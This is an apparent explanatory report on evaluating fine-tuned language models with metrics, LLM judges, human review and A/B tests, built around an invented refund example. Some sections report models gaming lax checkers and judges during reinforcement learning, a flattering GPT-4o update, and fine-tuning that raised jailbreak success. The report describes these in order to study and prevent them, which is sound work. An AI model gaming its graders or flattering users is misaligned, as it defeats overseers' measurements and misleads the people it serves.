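# Combining automatic metrics, LLM judges, human review and A/B tests in evaluating fine-tuned language models

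## Fine-tuned models and the four ways of evaluating them

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further for a particular purpose, such as answering a bank's customers or drafting letters in a firm's house style. The existing model can already write fluently on most subjects. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a much smaller dataset from the intended task. A project usually produces many versions of the model, and the team must decide which to keep and whether to release it to customers.

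Teams can use four kinds of evidence to make that choice. An automatic metric is a score computed by a fixed rule, such as whether an answer matches a reference word for word. An LLM judge is a second large language model that grades the answers of the model under test. In human review, people rate, compare or closely read the answers. An A/B test randomly assigns real users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Methods later in this list generally cost more and take longer. They also tend to come closer to measuring what the team cares about, though this pattern is less consistent.

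### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and good answers. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer a higher probability, computed one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(yₜ) over the answer's tokens, where π(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to token yₜ given the request and the answer's earlier tokens.

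Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which somebody has marked one answer as better. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives the example of a shop assistant with a cheerful brand voice. A customer asks when a gadget will arrive. Both replies ask for the order number, but the preferred one is warm and the rejected one is curt. The method suits qualities like tone, where people have preferences but no single answer is correct.

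In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) skipped the supervised stage for the support agent they eventually deployed. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, and trained it on 4,270 past support conversations, sampling eight answers at a time for each. The reward depended largely on whether the records the agent had looked up supported the factual claims in its answer. GPT-5.5 made the judgments behind that reward and also judged the finished agent offline, which is a good reason to seek evidence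 from another source as well.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service that saves one after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) and attaches its validation loss, which is the same −log probability, averaged per token, on examples kept out of training. The sample record shows a loss of 0.134, or a typical probability of about 87% for each reference token. Earlier checkpoints are worth keeping because a model can overfit, memorising its training examples and getting worse on new ones. OpenAI is winding this service down and no longer admits new users, but checkpoints work the same way elsewhere.

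### What counts as better

Even on the target task, which of two models is better can depend on the measure. Stoianov and colleagues compared a supervised version of their agent with a reinforcement-trained one on 500 stored conversations. The judge flagged unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 13.6% of the supervised version's text answers and 8.6% of the reinforcement-trained version's. The reinforcement-trained version also gave a text answer more often (88.9% of the time against 60.2%), rather than asking a question, handing over to a person or leaving the topic. But its responses met the customer's actual need less often, 71.5% of the time against 80.4%.

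Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose software tools and tracked older skills, including coding and instruction-following. Two training settings ended 1.03 percentage points apart on the new task, but the lower-scoring one kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. Losing some coding ability may not matter for a support assistant, since few customers want help with Python, but losing instruction-following would matter a great deal.

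Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, even when nothing in the training data would give a team reason to check. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that training the older models Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on harmless data, such as maths problems and code, raised the success rate of attacks designed to draw out harmful answers.

Tone can be reason enough to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which are tests on stored prompts before release, and users in a small A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

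### One answer, four verdicts

In an invented example, a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks when the money will come back. According to the shop's help page, staff approve refunds within 5 days of receiving a photo, and the bank transfer then takes up to 10 more days. The fine-tuned assistant replies: "I'm so sorry about the kettle. Please upload a photo on your orders page, and the money will be in your account within 5 days." The reply is polite and easy to follow, but it is wrong about the timing, because the refund can take up to 15 days.

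| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Result for the kettle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | The answer and a fixed rule, sometimes with a reference answer | A number, or pass/fail | Pass: it names the orders page, and "5 days" occurs in the help page |
| LLM judge | The request, the answer, the help page and written grading instructions | A verdict or score, often with a reason | Pass: courteous, on topic, and the figure has a source |
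| Human review | The same material, plus the reviewer's knowledge of the shop | A rating, a comparison or a written criticism | Fail: approval takes 5 days, the money up to 15 |
| A/B test | Live requests, split at random between two versions | A difference in some outcome, such as the share of requests resolved | One more "resolved" request: the customer thanks the assistant and leaves |

A judge with more precise grading instructions might well have caught the error, and a tired reviewer might have missed it. Stoianov and colleagues give a very similar mistake as an example of how their own agent can fail. The agent promises the bonus itself within 96 hours, but the 96 hours on the help page refers to a status update.

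The A/B test records the conversation as a single 1 in the average, without assessing the answer itself. If the customer comes back angry on day six, the test registers the failure only if the team also counts repeat contacts, as Stoianov and colleagues did for this reason. Validation loss depends on the probability of a stored reference answer, so the kettle reply doesn't affect it.

### What each layer costs

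Automatic metrics cost almost nothing once the model has generated its answers, and they run in seconds or minutes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends rule-based checks wherever possible and LLM judges for the rest.

The cost of using an LLM judge depends on how much text it processes. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) calculates a cost of $0.014 per conversation turn for enterprise support, or about $6.60 for 469 turns, based on about 3,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 400 output tokens at $12 per million. Shorter texts cost less to judge, around $0.001 per TikTok comment in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). *Why not just ship it*, by the makers of the commercial support agent Fin, reports that judges grade a few thousand replayed conversations in under an hour.

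The price of human ratings varies widely. People paid £9 an hour labelled the same TikTok comments for $0.083 each. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers paid everybody and kept only some of the work. Each hundred took one to two hours. *Metric Match* (2026) puts expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) found that an LLM judge was about 15 times faster than human annotators on 522 support cases. Recruiting and training reviewers takes additional time.

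An A/B test has no fee per verdict, but it takes time and exposes some customers to the worse version. Anthropic estimates that a test takes days or weeks. Fin runs its tests in whole weeks because its customers differ by day of the week. Stoianov and colleagues compared five agents over nine days with 19,118 customers, then tested the winner for another eight days with about 17,500 conversations on each side. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank limits the damage from a bad version by starting each variant on 1% of traffic. The control group can also be the one that loses out. This was probably the case in the nine-day trial, where the old bot closed 63.3% of conversations without a human operator and the four new agents closed between 78.6% and 85.2%.

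### Four decisions

The earliest decision is whether to stop or continue while training is still running. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the reinforcement learning loop continues until the data run out or the team stops it at a chosen checkpoint. The team needs evidence quickly, and a mistake mostly wastes computing time.

Choosing a checkpoint means comparing candidates, so scores that are too high by the same amount for every candidate don't affect the choice. Stoianov and colleagues used judge scores to shortlist candidates, and specialists then read the candidates' responses on 20 dialogues to look for erratic or inappropriate behaviour.

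A release decision is different because it also needs an absolute standard. The same team required that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments contain a critical error. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 segments sampled. The release rule determines how to weigh this standard against the other evidence.

Teams need to keep checking that a model works after release, because customers start to ask about products that did not exist when the tests were written. At Fin, LLM judges continue to score samples of live conversations and people continue to read them. Fin adds new kinds of failure to the next offline test. Gupta and colleagues describe the same arrangement at Nubank as two loops, a fast one on stored or simulated conversations and a slow one on production results. Monitoring figures depend on how errors are defined. Stoianov and colleagues report consultation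 errors in 12.07% of 13,615 conversations reviewed after launch, but this figure counts errors of every kind, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.7% figure.

### The running example

The calculations in the rest of this report use the example of the shop with the broken kettle, with invented numbers. The shop's team has fine-tuned a customer-support assistant, saved 12 checkpoints and kept 2,000 customer requests out of training. Each verdict from the LLM judge costs $0.01, and each human rating costs $5. The version now in service resolves 70% of live requests.

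The two prices are unmeasured, illustrative figures from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026). Both are plausible. A cent is close to the enterprise-support estimate, and $5 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour, which is well above crowdwork rates and far below an oncologist's. The 70% is also in a realistic range. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% after a switch to a custom-trained model, though Intercom is describing its own product.

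If 12 checkpoints each answer 2,000 requests, there are 24,000 answers to grade. Grading them all would cost $240 with the LLM judge and $120,000 with human reviewers, who would cost $10,000 for a single checkpoint. This difference is why judges are appealing, and it raises the question, discussed later, of how many human ratings to buy alongside them.

### Noise and bias

Suppose that one checkpoint gives an acceptable answer to 70% of the 2,000 stored requests. (The match with the live figure is for convenience; nothing guarantees that the two agree.) Another 2,000 requests from the same customers would have given a slightly different percentage. The standard error measures how much such results typically vary. Each answer counts as 1 or 0. If the true share of 1s is p, a single answer has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard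 error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000) ≈ 0.0102, or about 1.0 percentage point.

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 70% give or take 2 points. With 200 requests, the margin would be 6.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as much data because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. When two versions are each tested on their own 2,000 requests, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.45 points, so a true gain of 2 points could easily go undetected.

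The formula assumes that requests are independent. Several messages from one annoyed customer are not, so Stoianov and colleagues resampled whole customers to compute the intervals for their A/B test. The formula is also inaccurate near 0% and 100%. Their reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of 800 conversations, for which the formula gives an interval of about 0.2% to 1.5%, but the interval they report is 0.4% to 1.8%.

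All this is noise, which is error that has no fixed direction and shrinks as data accumulate. LLM judges also add noise. At Fin, a judge that grades the same answer twice sometimes reverses its verdict, so the team relies on averages rather than single verdicts.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more data do not reduce it. If the shop's judge overstates the pass rate by 5 percentage points, it will do so on 2,000 requests and on 2 million, even though the standard error at 2 million is only 0.03 points. For example, when people checked Fin's judges for rule-following, they found them too harsh. Without that check, the company would have gone on blocking good changes. The choice of test requests can also introduce bias. The 500 conversations in the offline benchmark of Stoianov and colleagues were all ones that the old bot had failed to handle, so scores on them do not show how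 well a bot handles ordinary traffic.

The same team also had other models re-grade the same answers. GPT-5.5, the original judge, had flagged 13.6% of the supervised agent's answers and 8.6% of the reinforcement-trained agent's, while Kimi K3 flagged 4.5% and 1.5%. The answers were identical, so sampling error in the choice of conversations cannot explain the gap between the judges. Both judges ranked the two agents the same way, which is enough for choosing between them, but a release limit of 5% flagged answers would fail both agents under GPT-5.5 and pass both under Kimi K3. The ranking is reliable only if a judge's bias affects every candidate equally. A judge that scores long answers higher will give an advantage to whichever checkpoint writes more, and adding requests will not correct this.

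## What automatic metrics can and cannot detect

A fixed scoring rule always gives the same answer the same score, so it adds no grading noise. It can still be biased, and the direction of the bias depends on whether it compares probabilities, final answers, program behaviour or wording.

### Validation loss and perplexity

Validation loss is the average −log probability per reference token. Researchers often report it as perplexity, exp(loss), which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The loss of 0.134 in OpenAI's sample record corresponds to a perplexity of 1.14.

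Loss can be computed without generating answers and responds to small changes in the model, so teams often use it to pick a checkpoint. But it gives every token equal weight. Suppose the shop's reference reply about the kettle has 40 tokens, including the "15" in "15 days". Model A gives a probability of 0.9 to the other 39 tokens and 0.1 to the "15", for a loss of 0.160. Model B gives 0.85 to all 40, for a loss of 0.163. Model A has the lower loss, but at that point in the reply it would write the correct deadline only 10% of the time, compared with 85% for model B.

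### Exact match and multiple choice

Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference, usually ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. It suits closed questions, such as which department should handle a ticket. In a multiple-choice test, the program compares the chosen option with the key. Guessing inflates the score. If a model knows a share t of the answers and guesses the rest among k options, its accuracy is a = t + (1 − t)/k, so t = (ka − 1)/(k − 1). A model that scores 40% on four-option questions therefore knows about 20% of the answers.

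Matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular programs that compare maths answers with a reference. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, because they can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They accepted a smaller share of correct answers when the models under test were stronger.

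A program that misses correct answers can reverse a ranking. If model A is right 72% of the time and the program recognises 86% of its correct answers, it scores 61.9%. If model B writes more plainly and is right 70% of the time, with 92% of its correct answers recognised, it scores 64.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. So a team that changes its checker halfway through a project has to rescore everything.

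### Checks that run the output

Unit tests run generated code on inputs with known results. A format validator checks that the answer can be parsed, for instance as JSON (a standard data format), and contains the required fields. For an assistant that can issue refunds, a script can check the order record afterwards to verify that the right customer got the right amount.

Unit tests, unlike matching rules, tend to err by accepting wrong answers, because a few test cases don't catch every faulty program. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) re-examined 873 coding attempts from a set that had served as fine-tuning data. In 19.4% of them, the code had passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case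 described in the bug report. Asking a language model for more tests does not easily solve this, since 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote rejected the correct solution.

The software around a check can also go wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, describes a rewrite that deleted a judge's grading instructions. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded every rating as 3 out of 5. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. Counting unreadable outputs as failures and reporting how often they occur would have exposed the problem.

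### Overlap with a reference answer

Researchers built BLEU for machine translation in 2001 and later ROUGE for summaries. Both count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that an answer shares with a reference. BLEU is B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), where pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in the reference, and B is a penalty below 1 for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the answer. Many people report F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in the reference.

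Take the reference "The money can take up to 15 days to reach your account."

| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase: "You should see the refund within 15 days." | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong: "The money can take up to 5 days to reach your account." | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The paraphrase has eight words, of which "the", "15" and "days" occur in the twelve-word reference. Precision is 3/8, recall is 3/12, and F1 is 0.30. The paraphrase's BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The wrong answer matches eleven of the twelve words, all but the one the customer asked about.

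*BERTScore* (2019) gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model turns each token into a vector, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between token i of the answer and token j of the reference. Precision averages the best match for each of the answer's m tokens, P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ. Recall does the same for the reference's tokens, and F1 combines the two as before. The paraphrase scores higher under this metric because "refund" and "money" have similar vectors. The wrong answer still scores high because, even if the "5" got no credit, the other eleven words would match almost perfectly.

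Word-overlap scores are mostly no longer used for open-ended replies, but they are still used where a model must quote a passage. One of Wahi's checks passed a quotation only if the words it shared with the reference made up at least half of all the words appearing in either. If the reference is a 50-word clause and the model quotes only the 20 words that matter, the quotation scores 20/50 and fails, though human reviewers accepted such answers.

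### Faults that pass every check

Together, these metrics can detect a broken format, a wrong final answer and, with the right test set, the loss of a general ability. They don't detect that the reply "Refund times vary, and our help page has the details" is true, polite and correctly formatted but useless. They also miss the problem when an assistant tells an angry customer that no decent shop would make anyone wait, and then gives the correct deadline. A misleading tone is even harder to detect. If the shop has approved the refund, every word of "Great news, your refund is on its way!" may be defensible, but the reply leaves the customer expecting money tomorrow.

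A team can ban a phrase after seeing it cause harm, but no list of phrases would have covered the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, because it was worded in too many different ways.

### Testing for lost abilities

Evaluators check for lost abilities by running the parent model and the fine-tuned model on the same general tests. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 pairs in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Sixteen of the fine-tuned models were popular downloads, eight specialised in maths and eight in coding. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

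The models improved steeply at the skills they were fine-tuned for. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the maths models averaged 56.0%, against 11.3% for the models they were fine-tuned from. General scores fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as those on length and format, the maths models fell from 71.3% to 52.7% and the coding models from 75.0% to 45.1%. The nutrition models fared worst. When given a meal description in a language other than English and told to answer in that language, they did so 1.9% of the time, against 77.3% for their parent models. One estimated the carbohydrates in the message "Hello, world!", and as a group they recognised that a message was not about food 22.6% of the time, down from 98.8%.

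The 33.2-point loss is a plain average of eleven results, and those last two raise it. Without them the average loss is 23.7 points, which is still large.

Other researchers have found much less damage. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic loss on German general benchmarks after training on clinical text. Part of the difference is probably due to what the tests measure. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which mainly test knowledge, while many of Tang's largest drops were in following instructions. When Harmon and colleagues read the specialised models' answers, they too found weaker instruction-following.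 For example, a coding model added code to its answer about a US president. A shop that trains only on refund tickets should expect results closer to those of the nutrition models.

Averages can also hide losses. Harmon and colleagues therefore count how many answers go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. They then subtract the right-to-wrong flips expected from lucky guesses. As a share of all questions, these are (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁), where a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of answer options. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, with 60 flips in each direction. Guessing explains about 13 of the 60 right-to-wrong flips. For the other 47 or so, the model has lost knowledge it had before training or can no longer produce it when asked in this way.

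### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The same question-by-question approach makes it easier to tell which of two models is better. Some requests are hard for every model, and when both models answer the same requests, that shared difficulty cancels out. For each prompt i, take the difference in scores dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference:

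SE = √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/(n − 1).

With pass/fail scores, only the prompts on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. Suppose checkpoint A passes 72% of the shop's 2,000 requests and checkpoint B passes 70%. A alone passes 230 (11.5%) and B alone passes 190 (9.5%). The variance of the per-request difference is 0.115 + 0.095 − 0.02² ≈ 0.21, so the standard error is √(0.21/2,000), or 1.02 points. It would be about 1.4 points if each checkpoint were tested on a separate set of 2,000 requests. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from just below 0 to about 4 points, so the lead narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

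To plan a test in advance, a team needs a guess at the variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. At 70% that is 0.21. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula gives

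n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ² = 7.84 × 0.21/0.02² ≈ 4,100 prompts.

Testing each model on a separate set of prompts would require about 8,200 prompts per model. The shop has 2,000, which gives it only about an even chance of detecting a 2-point gain.

Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the variance without requiring more customers. Part of the variance comes from the choice of prompts, and part from the model answering the same prompt differently on different tries. Averaging K answers per prompt divides the second part by K, and Wang found that this part is usually the larger. If it accounts for 0.14 of the total variance of 0.21, four answers per prompt reduce the total to 0.07 + 0.14/4 = 0.105, and about 2,060 prompts are enough. This requires generating and grading four times as many answers, which costs very little with a fixed grading rule. Miller advises against lowering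 the model's temperature (the setting that controls how varied its answers are) to reduce the randomness, because that changes the model under test.

These figures assume independent prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles both pairing and grouped questions. Mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make correct intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

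### Contaminated test sets

These calculations don't help if the model has already seen the answers. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such contamination in four base models, the general-purpose models that fine-tuning often starts from. They gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test set, with answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it was in the prompt.

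Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, including a typo ("examble"). Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. ERNIE could surely solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them, so its real ability lies between the two scores. For the other models, a low leak count doesn't prove that their training data were clean.

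Test set contamination makes it harder to tell whether a model has lost abilities during fine-tuning. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) points out that further training can overwrite memorised test questions. A benchmark score may therefore fall because the model has forgotten those questions, even though its abilities are intact.

Teams can also contaminate their own tests. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks, while one fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.27%. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared matched training runs with and without contaminated data and found inflated scores on some benchmarks but not on others. The shop's most likely problem is duplicates. Customers send the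 same complaint twice, and staff paste the same reply into hundreds of tickets, so holding out 2,000 requests at random will leave near-copies in the training data. It is safer to hold out every request from some customers and every request from the most recent weeks.

### Models that learn to pass the checker

In reinforcement learning, a model can raise its score without seeing the test by exploiting gaps in the checker. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about trains. The model had to state a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". One checker tested only whether the output labelled every listed train correctly, so a model could pass by listing the trains and their directions without stating a rule. The other checker renamed the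 trains first, so a list of the original names would fail but a real rule would still work.

The two training runs differed only in the checker they used. With the lax checker, the lax and strict scores rose together until about step 250. Then the lax score kept climbing while the strict one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the lax checker caused the gap, although the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

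Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that how often a checker makes errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions at random lowered a model's score on a maths test by less than 4 points. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the true pass rate from 85.6% to 0.6%.

The shop's check on the kettle answer has the same flaw, because it accepts any figure on the help page. Used as a reward, it would teach the assistant to quote figures from the help page whether or not they answer the question. The equivalent of renaming the trains would be to change the 15 days on the help page to 21 and see whether the answer changes too. Using an LLM judge instead does not avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a weak judge supplied the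 reward in medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%.

### When a rule should overrule a judge

Wahi argues that where a fixed check and an LLM judge both apply, a rejection by the check should stand whatever the judge concludes. The argument is strong. A fixed check is unaffected by persuasive writing, gives repeatable results, and costs almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to run it first.

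Wahi's evidence for the rule is weaker than the argument for it. Over roughly fifty rounds of prompt changes, the checks logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, an LLM reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those six show that the reviewer's approval was a poor guide to the pass rate, but finding them took a full rerun of the tests. Two other changes broke a limit stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions. Another deleted the grading instructions, which Wahi says a human audit caught. The study included no comparison run without the checks.

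The rule also needs a qualification, because most checks are reliable in only one direction. An exact-match program is almost always right when it accepts an answer but often wrong when it rejects one, so letting its rejections overrule a judge would throw away good answers. Huang and colleagues instead had a language model recheck only the rejected answers. This raised the share of correct answers recognised by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%. Using the combination as a training reward raised average maths accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%, but some language models fine-tuned to check answers were easy to game.

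| Check | If the answer fails | If the answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format, required fields present | Reject it | Ask the judge about the content |
| Refund matches the order record | Reject it | Accept the amount; ask the judge about the rest |
| Exact match with a reference | Ask the judge | Accept the final answer |
| Unit tests that the reference solution passes | Reject it | Look further, since the tests may be too few |
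| Word-overlap threshold | Ask the judge | Ask the judge |

Even a reliable check tests only for what somebody thought to specify. The shop could add a rule that rejects any refund answer containing "5 days". This would catch the kettle reply that the judge passed, but it would also reject "We'll approve the refund within 5 days, and the bank can take up to 10 more", which is what the customer needed to know.

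## How an LLM judge reaches a verdict and how far it agrees with people

An LLM judge can respond to the meaning of a reply, so it could in principle detect that the kettle customer may wait 15 days rather than 5, but in the earlier example it missed the error. Some such misses are caused by the judge's prompt, and others by the judge model itself.

### One judge call, step by step

A program assembles the judge's prompt, sends it to the model and extracts the verdict from its output. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes the template that Dropbox used for its workplace assistant, Dash. The prompt contains the user's query, the assistant's answer, the source text when there is one and occasionally a reference answer, followed by questions such as whether the source supports every factual claim. The judge returns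 scores and an explanation in JSON. In the sample output, an answer gets 4 for factual accuracy but 1 for citations, because it cited a source that was not in the context.

The grading instructions are called the rubric. If the shop's rubric has only the criterion "accurate and helpful", the judge can find the 5 days on the help page and pass the reply. If the rubric instead has the question "Does the reply give the total time until the money arrives, including the bank transfer?", the judge has to add the two periods together.

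Many prompts also ask the judge to reason before giving a score. A model writes its output from start to finish, so an explanation that follows the score cannot change it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of reasoning first with GPT-4 on maths questions. With a plain prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When it had to solve the problem before grading, it accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20, often because it copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20.

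The program that reads the verdict needs a rule for output it cannot parse. Wahi's scoring program silently recorded a 3. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar problem in its own experiment, in which two judges debated each verdict. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first and last rounds. But the program had counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and had not saved the raw text, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

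### Choosing a format

In single scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time. This gives an absolute score, which a release standard needs, and the amount of judging grows only in proportion to the number of answers. The choice of scale matters somewhat. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match with human scores on a scale of 0 to 5. However, two replies of slightly different quality may both get a 4.

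Pairwise comparison shows the judge two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It works well for picking up small differences in tone or clarity, but it can become expensive. Twelve checkpoints make 66 pairs, so comparing every pair on the shop's 2,000 requests takes 132,000 verdicts and costs $1,320, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each checkpoint only with the version in service takes 24,000 verdicts and costs $240. Pairwise verdicts also don't show whether either answer is good enough. If both replies wrongly promise the money in 5 days, the warmer one still wins.

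Reference-guided grading adds a known good answer to the judge's prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had LLM judges score each answer separately and measured how often the answer people preferred got the higher score. References raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

References can also make a judge less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find false sentences in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. The judge scored 0.769 with the original article, but 0.618 when they added a correct summary written by a person, probably because it flagged true sentences that the human summary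 left out. On questions with a single right answer, adding a reference raised the score by 0.051. The shop should therefore supply references for deadlines and refund amounts, but not for apologies, which can take many forms.

A checklist replaces the overall grade with yes/no questions. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Checklists make verdicts more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a fixed checklist raised the correlation between different judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82, though judges that agree can still be wrong. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement with people rose by about 20 points when judges chose between two grades instead of three, partly because two options leave fewer ways to disagree.

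The choice of questions matters most. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested several rubrics on reports, some of which had missed a finding. When asked for a free-form verdict, the judges passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of those with a missed finding, because the prompt didn't tell them to check for completeness. The judges passed at least 95.8% of correct reports when they used a handwritten checklist, but at most 4.2% when they used a generated one.

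The verdict also depends on how the program combines the answers. If a reply must pass all 12 checks, and good replies pass each one 95% of the time independently, only 54% of good replies pass. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, instead uses the share of all criteria met. Under that rule, the kettle reply could score 80% by meeting every criterion out of five except the one about the deadline. The shop would do better to make the deadline check compulsory and count the rest.

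### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether its judge is any good, the shop has people rate 200 answers that the judge has also graded.

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Judge: fail | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here (126 + 36)/200 = 81%. A judge that passed every answer would still reach 70%.

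Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance. People accept 70% of the answers and the judge passes 75%. If each gave out verdicts at random at those rates, both would say yes 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time and both would say no 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, so they would agree on 60%. Then

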